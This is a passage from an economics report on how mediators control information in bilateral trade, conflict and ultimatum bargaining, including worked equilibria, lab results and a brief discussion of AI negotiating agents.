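Schottmüller finds the exact solution for the case where each side has two possible values. One side learns its value exactly. The other sometimes gets the bad message when its value is good, just often enough to bring the rents down to what the gains can cover. In a search over a fine grid of cases, this policy always achieved more than 95% of the first best. In the hardest case, good values are rare. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 4% and 0.01 otherwise, while the seller's is 0 with probability 4% and 0.99 otherwise. The best policy captures 95.4% of the possible gains there. If both sides know their values, a mediator who can only choose the trading rule can capture at most 89.2%.

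These figures assume that the two sides' messages are independent. If the mediator could see both values and tell both to each side, the two could reach the first best by trading at the midpoint whenever b was higher, but neither would have any privacy. One way of linking what the two sides learn also reaches the first best, without revealing either side's value to the other in advance.

### A fixed price and a shrinking interval

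*Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) is based on how mediators go back and forth between parties, meeting each in private. Its opening example is Ken Feinberg, whom a US judge appointed in 2019 to help settle the claims of more than 13,000 plaintiffs who said that the weed killer Roundup had caused their cancer. In a new kind of case like this, an expert mediator can tell each side things it doesn't know about its own prospects. In the model, neither side knows its own value at the start. The mediator decides what each side can learn about its value, but never sees the values.

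In the uniform example, the mediator first posts a price of 0.5. A clock, t, then runs from 0 to 0.5. At each moment, each side privately learns whether its value is exactly t, exactly 1 − t, or somewhere in between, a range that shrinks towards 0.5 as the clock runs. Either side can stop the clock and decide whether the item changes hands at 0.5, and the other side must comply. If both stop it at once, a coin toss determines who decides.

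Gottardi and Mezzetti show that it is an equilibrium for each side to stop the clock when, and only when, it learns its value. Suppose b is 0.8 and s is 0.35. At t = 0.2, the buyer learns that its value is 0.8, stops the clock and buys. The seller knows only that its own value is between 0.2 and 0.8, but that is enough to be sure that the buyer values the item more. If b is 0.45 and s is 0.3, the seller stops the clock at 0.3 and sells. If both sides had been fully informed and faced a price of 0.5, the buyer would have refused this trade. The side that stops has a value at one end of the interval and the other side's value lies inside it, so the item always goes to whoever values it more.

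We still need to check that both sides want to play this way. A side that has found its value does best by stopping. For example, a buyer with value 0.8 can stop and get the item for 0.5, while waiting would only give the seller a chance to stop first and keep it.

Now take a buyer that has not found its value by time t. Its value is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, so it expects 0.5. If it stops now, it gains nothing on average, whether it buys or not. If it carries on, it will end up buying whenever its value is higher than the seller's, which happens half the time. The higher of two random draws from an interval lies two-thirds of the way up on average, so in those cases its expected value is

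t/3 + 2(1 − t)/3 = (2 − t)/3.

Carrying on is therefore worth

1/2 × [(2 − t)/3 − 1/2] = (1 − 2t)/12,

which is positive until the clock runs out.

A seller that has not found its value can stop and get 0.5, either by selling at that price or by keeping an item it expects to be worth that much. If it carries on, half the time it keeps an item worth (2 − t)/3 on average, and half the time it sells for 0.5. Its expected payoff is 1/2 × (2 − t)/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, which exceeds 0.5 by the same (1 − 2t)/12. At the start, when t = 0, each side expects to gain 1/12, and together they expect to gain 1/6, which is the full first-best gain.

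Any price p from 1/3 to 2/3 works, not just 0.5, if the interval shrinks towards p. The buyer's expected gain is then (2/3 − p)/2 and the seller's is (p − 1/3)/2, so the mediator can divide the gains however it likes, up to giving everything to one side. At a price above 2/3, a buyer would do better to stop at the start and refuse. A price of 0.5 leaves a margin for error that the buyer-optimal policies in the previous section lacked, because neither side is close to indifferent at the outset.

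Gottardi and Mezzetti prove that a suitable price and schedule for shrinking the interval exist for any two continuous distributions of values. This holds even when the values are correlated, as they probably would be in a lawsuit, where both sides' prospects depend on what the court would decide. But an equal split of the gains is only certain when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the buyer's value is almost surely close to 0.5, while the seller's is equally likely to be close to 0 or 1. An equal split would require a price of about 0.25, but at that price the buyer would stop the clock immediately and buy something worth about 0.5. The price therefore has to be about 0.5, which gives the seller nearly all the gains.

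### Why a single round of learning is not enough

The procedure doesn't reach the first best if each side learns about its value all at once, in messages that don't depend on each other. To guarantee that the item goes to the side that values it more, each side would have to know its value almost exactly, since the other's value might be just above or just below it. But then the two sides would be in the setting Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, and the rents would exceed the gains from trade. Schottmüller's partitions are a compromise between allocating the item correctly and keeping the rents low.

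With the clock, learning ends as soon as one side finds its value. That side knows its value exactly, but it can already get its preferred outcome at the posted price, so it gains nothing by lying. The other side has learned just enough to confirm that the decision is right, and learns nothing more from the mediator. How much it learns depends on what the first side found, and independent messages can't create that dependence.

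This dependence matters more than the number of steps. Gottardi and Mezzetti describe another procedure in which each side learns something only once, one after the other. The seller learns s exactly and reports it to the mediator. The buyer then learns only whether b is above the reported value. In the uniform example, the mediator sets a price of (1 + s)/2, which is what the item is worth on average to a buyer whose value is above s. The seller has no reason to lie, because a higher report would raise the price but lose too many sales. Trade happens exactly when b is above s, but the seller takes the whole gain of 1/6. Tossing a coin to decide which side learns first would make the procedure fair before the toss but not after it. The procedure is also fragile, because a buyer who already had even slightly bad news about its value would refuse to pay the price.

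The gradual procedure also has a weakness, since it needs the side that didn't stop to comply. In the earlier example, the buyer with value 0.45 pays 0.5. It won't object at the time because, as far as it knows, the item is worth 0.5 on average. But when the two sides' values have different distributions, the side that didn't stop may expect a loss when the other stops, and only a prior promise will hold it to the deal.

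Gottardi and Mezzetti remove the need for such a promise by letting the parties trade the item back and forth. In each round, the buyer first learns whether its value is in the lowest remaining slice of the interval, and the seller learns whether its value is in the highest. If neither stops, the buyer buys the item for 0.5. Then the seller checks the lowest slice and the buyer checks the highest, and if neither stops, the seller buys the item back for 0.5. A party stops by declining the next exchange, so neither has to make a trade it expects to lose from. The outcome can be wrong only if both values fall in the same slice. With ten rounds in the uniform example, the expected loss is 0.25% of the possible gains.

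If the two sides can own the item jointly, the buyer can also pay 1/4 for a half share before either side learns anything. The mediator then tells each side its exact value, and whichever side reports the higher value buys the other's half. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that honest reporting is best in the uniform case if the price of that half is a third of the higher reported value. Neither side knows whether it will be buying or selling, so its incentive to overstate its value offsets its incentive to understate it. Each side again gains 1/12 in expectation. This too works only if the two sides can make the first deal before they know their values.

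### Whether an AI agent can start out ignorant

People who use AI agents usually tell the agents at the start what their values are, as Anthropic's staff did in the company's market. In the bargaining experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, each agent gets a card stating its exact private cost or value. In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an owner tells an agent to sell a used car for $15,000 and to accept no less than $12,000.

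If both agents know their own values, the clock is useless because each agent would stop it immediately and a coin toss would determine which of them decided. The expected total gain would be 1/8, the same as when informed parties face a fixed price of 0.5. If only one agent knows its value, that agent gets all of the 1/8. For example, an informed buyer's agent stops the clock at the start and buys if b is above 0.5, while the seller gets 0.5 for something worth 0.5 on average. The table gives the expected gains of the buyer and then the seller in each case.

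| | Seller's agent starts ignorant | Seller's agent knows s |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent starts ignorant** | 1/12, 1/12 | 0, 1/8 |
| **Buyer's agent knows b** | 1/8, 0 | 1/16, 1/16 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means secretly telling one's agent the value. An agent that stops at the very start reveals that it was told, because an honest agent would almost never stop then. But it can hide this by waiting a little. For example, a buyer's agent that knows its value is 0.6 can stop at t = 0.1, as if it had just discovered a value of 0.9. The mediator doesn't see the values, so it can't distinguish this agent from an honest one in a single case.

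Learning values step by step helps only if the owners, as well as their agents, don't know the values in advance. An owner who knew its value could tell the mediator instead of its agent and let the mediator release the information slowly, but it would have the same reasons to misreport the value to the mediator as to the other side. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would then apply to the owners.

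In some purchases, both sides could plausibly start out unsure of their own values. A firm buying a dataset or a used machine may know what it needs but not how well this item meets the need, and a mediator with access to the item could control how much the firm's agent finds out. The seller would have to be just as unsure what keeping the item is worth. Neither side has to be completely ignorant. In one of Gottardi and Mezzetti's examples, each side's value is a weighted average of a part it knows from the start and a part it doesn't, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.5, the first best is still possible if the weight on the known part is no more than about 0.31. At that limit, a buyer whose known part is as high as possible expects a value of 0.66 and could stop learning at once for an expected gain of 0.16. It is just willing to wait, because when the seller turns out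 to value the item more, the buyer's own value averages 0.5, so on average it loses nothing by not buying. Someone selling a used car who already knows the lowest price they would accept is well past this limit.

The mediator must also be able to control how much the agents learn. Gottardi and Mezzetti suggest that the mediator might release facts about the item, which each side privately translates into a value, or that the sides might investigate for themselves while the mediator makes sure they stop where they promised to. The second approach is difficult with people, because they can always seek more information. It may be easier with software agents, since hardware that isolates an agent could limit what information reaches it. The agent's owner could still investigate separately, but couldn't pass the results to the agent during the bargaining.

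Privacy is the easiest of the three assumptions to relax. Gottardi and Mezzetti assume that values stay private to make the problem harder, and note that efficiency would be easier to achieve if the mediator or the other side could see them. But owners may want privacy for its own sake. In the used-car test, the buyer's agent opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. An agent has nothing to reveal if it knows only an interval for its owner's value and the other side knows that interval too.

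Stopping the clock reveals a party's value. If a buyer stops at t = 0.2 and buys, the seller can infer that the buyer's value was 0.8. This can't change the price of the current deal, but it could hurt the buyer if the two meet again. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) studies this problem in ordinary haggling. In its example, cryptography prevents an insurer from reading a customer's $3,000 budget, but the insurer can still infer it from how the customer's agent bargains. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the agent's behaviour. Random delays before stopping the clock would hide values in the same way, but the item would sometimes go to the wrong party.

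*Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that two agents who already know their own values can both benefit from revealing them gradually over a long exchange. But if those values are independent, no conversation can achieve more than the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, which is 84% of the possible gains when the values are uniformly distributed.

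## A dispute in which the mediator knows only what the parties report

When both sides already have their private information, a mediator that can't observe it has to ask. Even if it has no money to offer and no power to enforce a deal, the mediator can help in some disputes by collecting confidential reports and then giving advice that reveals only part of what it heard. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) traces this idea to a 1991 book by Roger Myerson, co-author of the impossibility theorem for trade, who called the deliberate blurring "obfuscation".

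*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who knows only what the parties report, using a simple model of conflict. Two parties claim the same resource, which is worth 1. Each is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows only its own strength. If they don't agree on a division, they fight, which reduces the resource's value to θ. Equally matched parties get θ/2 each. A strong party that fights a weak one gets a share p of what is left, and this payoff, pθ, is more than half the value of the original resource.

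Casella and colleagues use a version with round numbers. The resource is worth 100, and fighting reduces it to 70. A strong party takes all 70 from a weak one, and equally matched parties get 35 each. Fighting wastes 30, so some division would always be better for both. But if each party is strong with probability 1/2, a strong party that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 1/2 × 70 + 1/2 × 35 = 52.5 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split of 50.

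### Why a strong party must stay uncertain

A strong party that knew its opponent was weak would accept no less than 70. If the mediator always revealed the opponent's strength, it would therefore have to propose 70/30 whenever a strong party faced a weak one. This would tempt weak parties to claim to be strong. The mediator can deter them by sometimes quitting when both sides claim to be strong, which leads to a fight. A weak party that lied about its strength gets nothing from a fight with a strong one.

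Suppose the mediator commits to the following rule. If both parties report that they are weak, it proposes an equal split. If one reports strength and the other weakness, it proposes an equal split with probability a and 70/30 otherwise. If both report strength, it proposes an equal split with probability c and quits otherwise. If both parties report honestly and accept the proposals, they fight only when both are strong and the mediator quits. The chance of peace is 1 − (1 − c)/4, so the mediator wants c to be as high as possible.

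Two conditions limit it. The first is obedience for a strong party that hears a proposal of 50:

15c ≥ 20a.

The left side is what the party gains by not fighting a strong opponent (50 instead of 35), weighted by how often two strong parties hear this proposal. The right side is what it gives up by not fighting a weak one (50 instead of 70), weighted the same way. In general symbols, the condition is qc(1/2 − θ/2) ≥ (1 − q)a(pθ − 1/2).

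The second condition is incentive compatibility for a weak party. Admitting weakness must pay at least as much as claiming strength:

1/2 × 50 + 1/2 × [50a + 30(1 − a)] ≥ 1/2 × [50a + 70(1 − a)] + 1/2 × 50c.

On each side, the first term covers a weak opponent and the second a strong one. The condition simplifies to 1 + 4a ≥ 5c.

If the mediator never blurs its advice, a is 0, so c can be at most 1/5 and the chance of peace is 80%. Claiming to be strong is less rewarding when a is higher, so the mediator can quit less often. It can keep raising a and c together until the obedience condition holds with equality, at a = 3/8 and c = 1/2, where the chance of peace is 87.5%.

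Under this rule, a strong party that hears a proposal of 50 believes its opponent is weak with probability 3/7. It expects 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 from fighting, so it is just willing to accept. If it then learned that the opponent was weak, it would fight for 70. This would happen in 3/8 of the disputes between a strong and a weak party, and the chance of peace would drop to 68.75%.

The mediator must also rule out a double deviation, in which a strong party pretends to be weak and then rejects whatever the mediator proposes. The strong party would earn 52.5 this way, exactly what it would earn by reporting honestly. Weak parties have no reason to reject anything, since fighting gets them at most 35 against a weak opponent and nothing against a strong one.

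An arbitrator, who can impose a settlement, could do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would give a strong party 62.5 against a weak one, which the strong party would refuse if it could fight for 70 instead. The mediator gives the strong party 70 five times in eight and 50 three times in eight, which also averages 62.5. Hörner and colleagues proved that arbitration and mediation are equally effective for all values of q, p and θ in their model.

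Parties that talk directly can't copy the mediator's rule, because an honest admission of weakness goes straight to the opponent. They can achieve at most 80% in this example, and only with a shared random device to decide when the talks collapse. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure also rules out this kind of mediation, because it requires full transparency of all communications between the disputants.

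With these payoffs, the mediator can improve on direct talks only if the chance that a party is strong is between 40% and 57%. Above that range, strong parties accept an equal split without any help. Below it, a strong party would reject a proposal of 50 because it would think its opponent too likely to be weak. If the chance is 1/3, the mediator's best rule is to quit whenever both parties claim strength, and in a quarter of the cases where only one does. The probability of peace is then 77.8%, lower than when strong parties were more common. Bluffing is more tempting when most opponents are weak, so the mediator has to quit more often to deter it.

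A mediator also helps when fighting is very destructive, which in this version means it leaves less than two-thirds of the resource. In that case, a strong party might pretend to be weak to find out whether its opponent is weak too. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak parties.

A mediator's advantage over direct talks also depends on the hidden fact mattering to both sides. An earlier model by Fey and Ramsay found no such advantage. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to what the parties hide. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each party hides its own cost of fighting, which, unlike its strength, doesn't affect what its opponent can win.

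All of this requires a mediator that can commit to quitting. When both sides are strong, each would accept 50 rather than fight for 35, but the mediator must still quit half the time. If it never quit, a weak party could get 56.25 by claiming to be strong, compared with 43.75 by being honest. Hörner and colleagues argue that an unbiased mediator without this commitment is no more effective than direct talks.

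### Testing the mediator on people

Casella and colleagues tested the theory in 12 sessions with 12 people each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong in half the sessions and a 1/3 chance in the others. After practice rounds, everyone played three versions of the game, with new partners and new strengths in each round.

In the direct version, which lasted 20 rounds, each player sent the other the message "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. The computer version also lasted 20 rounds. Players sent their messages privately to a computer that followed the optimal rule, which was displayed on a screen in the lab throughout. In the third version, which lasted 30 rounds, players took turns as the mediator and could propose whatever they liked. A human mediator earned 60 if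 both players accepted the proposal, 20 if either rejected it and 40 for refusing to mediate, so that refusing would sometimes be worthwhile.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best equilibrium with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being strong: 1/2** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **Chance of being strong: 1/3** | | | | |
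| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong players were mostly honest in every version. But the computer produced no more peace than direct talk, and human mediators produced less. Peace rates under direct talk were close to the 59% and 44% that Casella and colleagues calculated for simple equilibria of that version, while the mediator produced less peace than the theory predicted.

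When the chance of being strong was 1/2, there were two main causes. Weak players often claimed to be strong, so the computer quit more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. And strong players who had reported honestly still rejected more than a third of the proposals of 50.

Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to the optimal rule having many equilibria, of which the theory describes only the most peaceful. In another equilibrium, all players report honestly, but strong players reject every proposal of 50. Accepting a proposal matters only if the opponent also accepts. If other strong players reject 50, a strong player's acceptance can matter only against a weak opponent, and the strong player would rather fight that opponent for 70. The chance of peace in this equilibrium is 56%.

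The best equilibrium is also fragile. Suppose weak players lie one time in ten. A strong player who reports honestly and is offered 50 is then slightly more likely than before to face a weak opponent. That player now expects 50.3 from fighting instead of 50, so rejecting the offer is better. If all strong players reject, the chance of peace falls from 87.5% to 53%. Casella and colleagues proved that whenever the optimal rule relies on blurring, any lying, however rare, makes a strong party that reported honestly want to reject the equal split.

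The players were more peaceful than this argument predicts. Given how much lying there was, strong players should have rejected every proposal of 50, but they accepted almost 60% of them. Most players' mistakes reduced their payoffs only slightly. In these sessions, 93% of players lost less than 5% of the best possible payoff when strong, and 64% did when weak. Choices that made little difference to a player's payoff could still lead to much more fighting.

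The computer also fell far short when the chance of being strong was 1/3 and the rule involved no blurring, so fragility can't be the whole explanation. In that case, a strong player facing an honest weak one could get 70 either by agreement or by fighting, so it lost nothing by hiding its strength and rejecting every proposal. Many strong players did something like this.

Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are strictly better than the alternatives, though they didn't test this. The two conditions above show how much this might lower the chance of peace. If the mediator proposes an equal split to 40% of strong pairs and 27% of mixed pairs, the chance of peace is 85%, only 2.5 points below the maximum. A strong player should then accept 50 even if weak players lie up to 23% of the time, provided that other strong players accept too. Under the optimal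 rule, a strong player should accept 50 only if weak players never lie. However, weak players in the lab lied more than 23% of the time, and the equilibrium in which strong players all reject 50 still exists under the changed rule.

### When honest reports leave the mediator with nothing to say

In some settings, an uninformed mediator can't give useful advice under any rule. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Fan, Shen and colleagues study a seller that knows the quality of its item and a buyer that knows only how much it cares about quality. Better items cost more to supply. The mediator collects a report from each side, quotes each a price and recommends whether to trade. It keeps the difference between the two prices.

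Fan and colleagues proved that no mechanism in this model can be incentive compatible, obedient and informative at the same time. If a mechanism is incentive compatible and obedient, the mediator must either always recommend trade or never recommend it.

The proof starts with the seller, which knows its own cost and so wants to trade with any buyer if the price is above that cost and with none if it is below. Every seller that profits from trade must also get the same price, or sellers would report whatever quality paid best. The mediator can therefore recommend trade only for items below some cutoff quality. The cutoff is the same for all buyers, so they must also all pay the same price, or they would all give the report that led to the lowest one. But the buyer can then infer that quality is low when the mediator recommends trade and high when it recommends against it.

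For example, suppose quality and the buyer's taste for it are both spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the buyer values the item at the product of the two. If the cutoff is 1.5, a recommendation to trade means that quality averages 1.25, so the least keen buyer will pay at most 1.25. A recommendation not to trade means that quality averages 1.75, so the keenest buyer will still want to buy at any price below 3.5. No single price is both low enough for the first buyer and high enough to deter the second.

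This version of obedience is more demanding than the usual one because a party told "don't trade" must not want to trade even if the other side were willing. Yet trade needs the consent of both, so neither party can trade if the other follows the advice. The conflict game is different because either party can start a fight.

Fan and colleagues' first way around the trilemma is to assume that every item costs the seller the same. The mediator can then pay the seller exactly that cost, so the seller earns nothing from trade and has no reason to lie about quality. In their example, supplying an item costs 2, and quality and taste are again between 1 and 2. The mediator recommends that a buyer with the highest taste, 2, trade at any quality for a price of 2.5. It recommends that a buyer with a taste of 1.75 trade only if quality is above 1.33, for a price of 2.67. The second buyer pays more because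 it learns more about the item from the recommendation. Like the optimal rule in the conflict game, this leaves one party indifferent, since the seller would lose nothing by lying.

The second way is to let the mediator veto trades, so that nobody can ignore a recommendation not to trade. Suppose supplying an item now costs 1.5 times its quality. The mediator again chooses the rule that earns it the most, and this time it approves only items below a quality cutoff, which is higher for keener buyers. Even the keenest buyer can't get an item with quality above 1.5. An item with quality 2 would be worth 4 to this buyer and cost 3 to supply, but the mediator would block the sale. If it approved the sale, it would have to pay more to sellers of worse items, who could claim that theirs were just as good.

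In the price-setting game that Dai and Merotto study, the mediator can reward a firm for reporting low demand by telling it more about its rivals. They show that the value of this information is half the variance of the recommendations that follow the report, and that it doesn't depend on the firm's true type. A firm will report honestly only if the information it would lose by lying is worth at least as much as what it would gain by influencing its rivals. In the trade model, the mediator can't reward the seller with information, because nothing the buyer knows affects what a sale at a given price is worth to the seller.

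No such reward can work if the firms that want to charge more benefit less than other firms when rivals charge more, as high-cost firms do. Even payments that depend on the reports would not help.

When the firms' private information is about demand, a mediator can help only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. How far depends on the firms' margins. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells half a unit less when it raises its own price by 1 and a quarter of a unit more when its rival does. If demand before any price effects averages 10, a mediator can help only if this demand could be lower than 2. If each unit costs 20 to produce, the threshold rises to 6, because firms with thinner margins gain less from higher rival prices and so have less reason to lie.

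If the firms exchanged public messages instead, they would learn nothing from each other in this setting as long as their prices were above cost. A firm's public message can influence its rivals, but only a mediator can make what the firm learns depend on what it reports.

### Offers and concessions over time

So far, the parties get one proposal and either accept or reject it. In many negotiations, they can keep waiting for the other side to give in. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) studies two parties dividing a dollar. Each may be inflexible, meaning it always insists on the same share. A flexible party can pretend to be inflexible, but once it reveals that it isn't, it has to concede. Suppose an inflexible party demands 70 cents. Without a mediator, two flexible parties will both hold out for 70 cents for a while, and the delay leaves both worse off. If their situations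 are the same, neither expects to do better than if it took the remaining 30 cents immediately.

John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US labor secretary, described a common remedy in which the mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a compromise and announces a deal only if both say yes. Neither side then has to show weakness by making the first concession. But Fanning (2021), in the published version of *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining*, found that this protocol helps only if it is noisy, meaning that the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal both sides have accepted.

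The noise is necessary because silence is informative. If the mediator always announces a deal when both sides accept 50 cents, a party that has accepted and hears nothing knows that the other side refused. It concludes that the other side is probably inflexible and soon settles for 30 cents. A flexible party can therefore get 70 cents from a flexible opponent by refusing the compromise and waiting a little. If the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both sides accept, a party that hears nothing has less reason to settle for 30 cents, so refusing the compromise becomes less attractive.

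Fanning (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, worked out the best rule. The mediator immediately asks both sides for their private information but waits before suggesting agreements. It tends to suggest agreements between two flexible parties early, and at first it holds back any agreement involving an inflexible one. The delay discourages flexible parties from pretending to be inflexible. The rule improves on bargaining without a mediator only if the probability that a party is inflexible is lower than the share it demands, which is 70% in the example.

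That condition applies when the parties care only about their average payoff. In the 2019 version, Fanning found that a mediator can always help parties that dislike risk, because it can replace an uncertain outcome of 30 or 70 cents with a certain 50. Fanning also cites a randomised trial in child custody disputes, in which 89% of mediated cases settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others. Human mediators do much more than filter information, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from filtering.

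In this model an arbitrator does strictly better than a mediator, but in the conflict game the two were equally effective. To do better, the arbitrator must sometimes impose disagreement, which may be hard to enforce if the parties can keep talking.

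## Dividing an uncertain sum with agents who dislike inequality

The parties in the earlier cases cared only about their own payoffs. People who bargain often also care about the other side's payoff, and some will turn down money to prevent an unequal split. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. The proposer keeps the rest if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder that cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer that knew this would offer next to nothing.

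Real offers are much higher. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, pooled 875 offers from experiments in several countries. Of these, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. In one experiment, the sum was worth three months' income to the Indonesian participants. Kindness explains only part of this. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, report that when the responder cannot refuse, the most common offer drops from half the sum to nothing. Many proposers evidently share because they expect responders to refuse low offers.

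### The smallest acceptable offer

Fehr and Schmidt explain the refusals by assuming that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. If a party receives x and the other side receives y, the party's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The weight α (alpha) measures how much the party minds having less than the other side, and β (beta) how much it minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. A party that is ahead would be just willing to hand a dollar to the other side if its β were 0.5. If its β were 1, it would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A party that is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other side at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 when α is 1 and $1.25 when α is 4.

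Now suppose the responder knows that the sum is X and receives an offer s of less than half. Accepting leaves it X − 2s behind the proposer, so its utility is s − α(X − 2s). Refusing gives both sides nothing and a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ αX/(1 + 2α).

This threshold is 20% of the sum when α is 1/3, 30% when α is 3/4, and a third when α is 1. It approaches half as α grows but stays below it, and the responder always accepts half or more. A selfish proposer that knows α offers exactly the threshold. A proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half regardless of the threshold. A proposer that doesn't know α has to weigh the gain from a lower offer against the higher chance of refusal, so some offers fail.

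The responder has to know the sum to apply the threshold. Fehr and Schmidt note that in all the experiments they consider, everyone knew how each person's choices would affect everyone's payoffs. A mediator that controls what the responder learns about the sum can therefore change which offers the responder will accept.

### A sum of 6 or 18

The following example is original to this report. Two parties can share a sum that is 18 with probability 0.3 and 6 otherwise, so it averages 9.6. Neither knows which it is. A mediator sees the sum and sends both parties the same message. The proposer is selfish, offers a fixed amount and keeps whatever is left. The responder has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and accepts when indifferent. Since the proposer knows no more than the responder, the responder learns nothing about the sum from the offer.

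If the mediator discloses everything, the proposer offers a third of the sum, either 2 out of 6 or 6 out of 18. The responder therefore receives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.20 on average.

If the mediator reveals less, the responder still knows how much money it is accepting, but not how much the proposer will keep. Let p be the probability it assigns to the larger sum. An offer s of up to 3, which is half the smaller sum, never gives the responder more than the proposer. The responder's expected utility is then s − (6 + 12p − 2s), so it accepts if s is at least 2 + 4p. This threshold is a third of the expected sum, which is also the average offer under full disclosure. Hiding the sum therefore makes no difference on average as long as p is 1/4 or less, which keeps the threshold at or below 3.

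Once the offer passes 3, the responder will be ahead if the sum turns out to be 6. Up to that point, an extra unit of money raises its utility by 3, because it gains the unit and the gap closes by 2. Beyond it, an extra unit still adds 3 if the sum is 18 but only 0.5 if the sum is 6, because it now widens the responder's lead by 2, at a cost of 0.25 each. The proposer has to raise its offer faster to make up for the risk that the sum is large. The responder is indifferent when

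p(3s − 18) + (1 − p)(0.5s + 1.5) = 0, or s = (39p − 3)/(5p + 1).

At p = 0.3, the offer is 3.48, so the responder gets 0.28 more by staying ignorant. As p increases, the slope of the required offer jumps from 4 to about 10.7 at p = 1/4. This kink would exist even if the responder didn't mind being ahead. With β = 0, the offer at p = 0.3 would be 3.38, because money beyond half the smaller sum would no longer reduce inequality when the sum is small.

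The mediator can get the responder still more by disclosing part of what it knows. The concave envelope from the first section gives the best policy for the responder's average money. The required offer starts at 2 when p is 0, rises in a straight line to the kink, and then climbs steeply before flattening out on its way to 6. The envelope is the straight line from the starting point that just touches the curve beyond the kink. The curve's slope there is 54/(5p + 1)², so the two meet where

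(s − 2)/p = 54/(5p + 1)².

Substituting the formula for s reduces this to 29p² − 10p − 1 = 0, which gives p ≈ 0.426 and an offer of 4.35. The line has a slope of about 5.52, so its height at the prior is 2 + 0.3 × 5.52 ≈ 3.65.

To produce these beliefs, the mediator always says "large" when the sum is 18 and says it with probability q when the sum is 6. After hearing "large", the responder believes the sum is 18 with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), which equals 0.426 when q is about 0.58. The parties hear "large" 70% of the time, and the proposer then offers 4.35. Otherwise they hear "small" and the proposer offers 2.

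| Signal policy | Responder's average money | Proposer's average money | Average gap in final payoffs | Responder's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 3.20 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 0 |
| No disclosure | 3.48 | 6.12 | 3.98 | 0 |
| Best for the responder's money | 3.65 | 5.95 | 4.47 | 0 |

The responder's utility stays at zero because the proposer always offers just enough to make accepting as good as refusing. The extra money only compensates the responder for extra inequality. Under full disclosure, the responder ends up 2 behind the proposer when the sum is 6 and 6 behind when it is 18. Under the policy that earns the responder the most money, it ends up 9.30 behind whenever the sum is 18, and 2.70 ahead when the sum is 6 and the mediator says "large". In this example, no policy produces a smaller average gap or leaves the proposer with more money than full disclosure does.

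The benefit of partial disclosure depends on the prior probability of the larger sum. If that probability were 0.2, the responder would earn 2.80 under either silence or full disclosure, but 3.10 under the best partial disclosure policy. If it were above 0.426, the mediator could do no better than to stay silent.

The proposer must also offer an amount rather than a share of the sum. A responder with α = 1 will accept a third of the sum whatever its size, so a proposer that can offer shares will always offer a third. The responder then gets 3.20 on average under any policy.

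### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The responder in this example dislikes ex post inequality, the gap between the payoffs the two sides actually receive. It might instead dislike ex ante inequality, the gap between their expected payoffs. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, illustrates the difference with two brothers who are football fans. One finds a ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to tell the other and toss a coin for it. The toss would give them equal chances, but only one brother would end up with the ticket.

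A responder that minds only ex ante inequality compares the offer with what it expects the proposer to keep. In the example, the lowest offer it accepts is a third of the expected sum, or 2 + 4p, for every p. This required offer is linear in p, with no kink, because a third of the expected sum never puts the responder ahead in expected payoffs. A signal policy can't change the average belief, so the responder receives 3.20 on average whatever the mediator discloses.

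The two ideas of fairness can also rank the same outcomes in opposite ways. For the three policies in the table, the proposer's average lead before anyone hears a message is 3.20 under full disclosure, 2.64 under no disclosure and 2.29 under the policy that maximises the responder's money. Concealment therefore narrows the gap in average payoffs, but it widens the average gap in final payoffs.

Saito combines the two concerns in a single formula,

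V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected U(final payoffs),

where U is the Fehr–Schmidt utility and δ (delta) is a weight between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only expected payoffs matter, and at δ = 0, only outcomes do. If the responder in the example gives the two concerns equal weight, it gets 3.28 with no disclosure and 3.36 under the best policy for its money. The most it can gain from concealment has fallen from 0.45 to 0.16.

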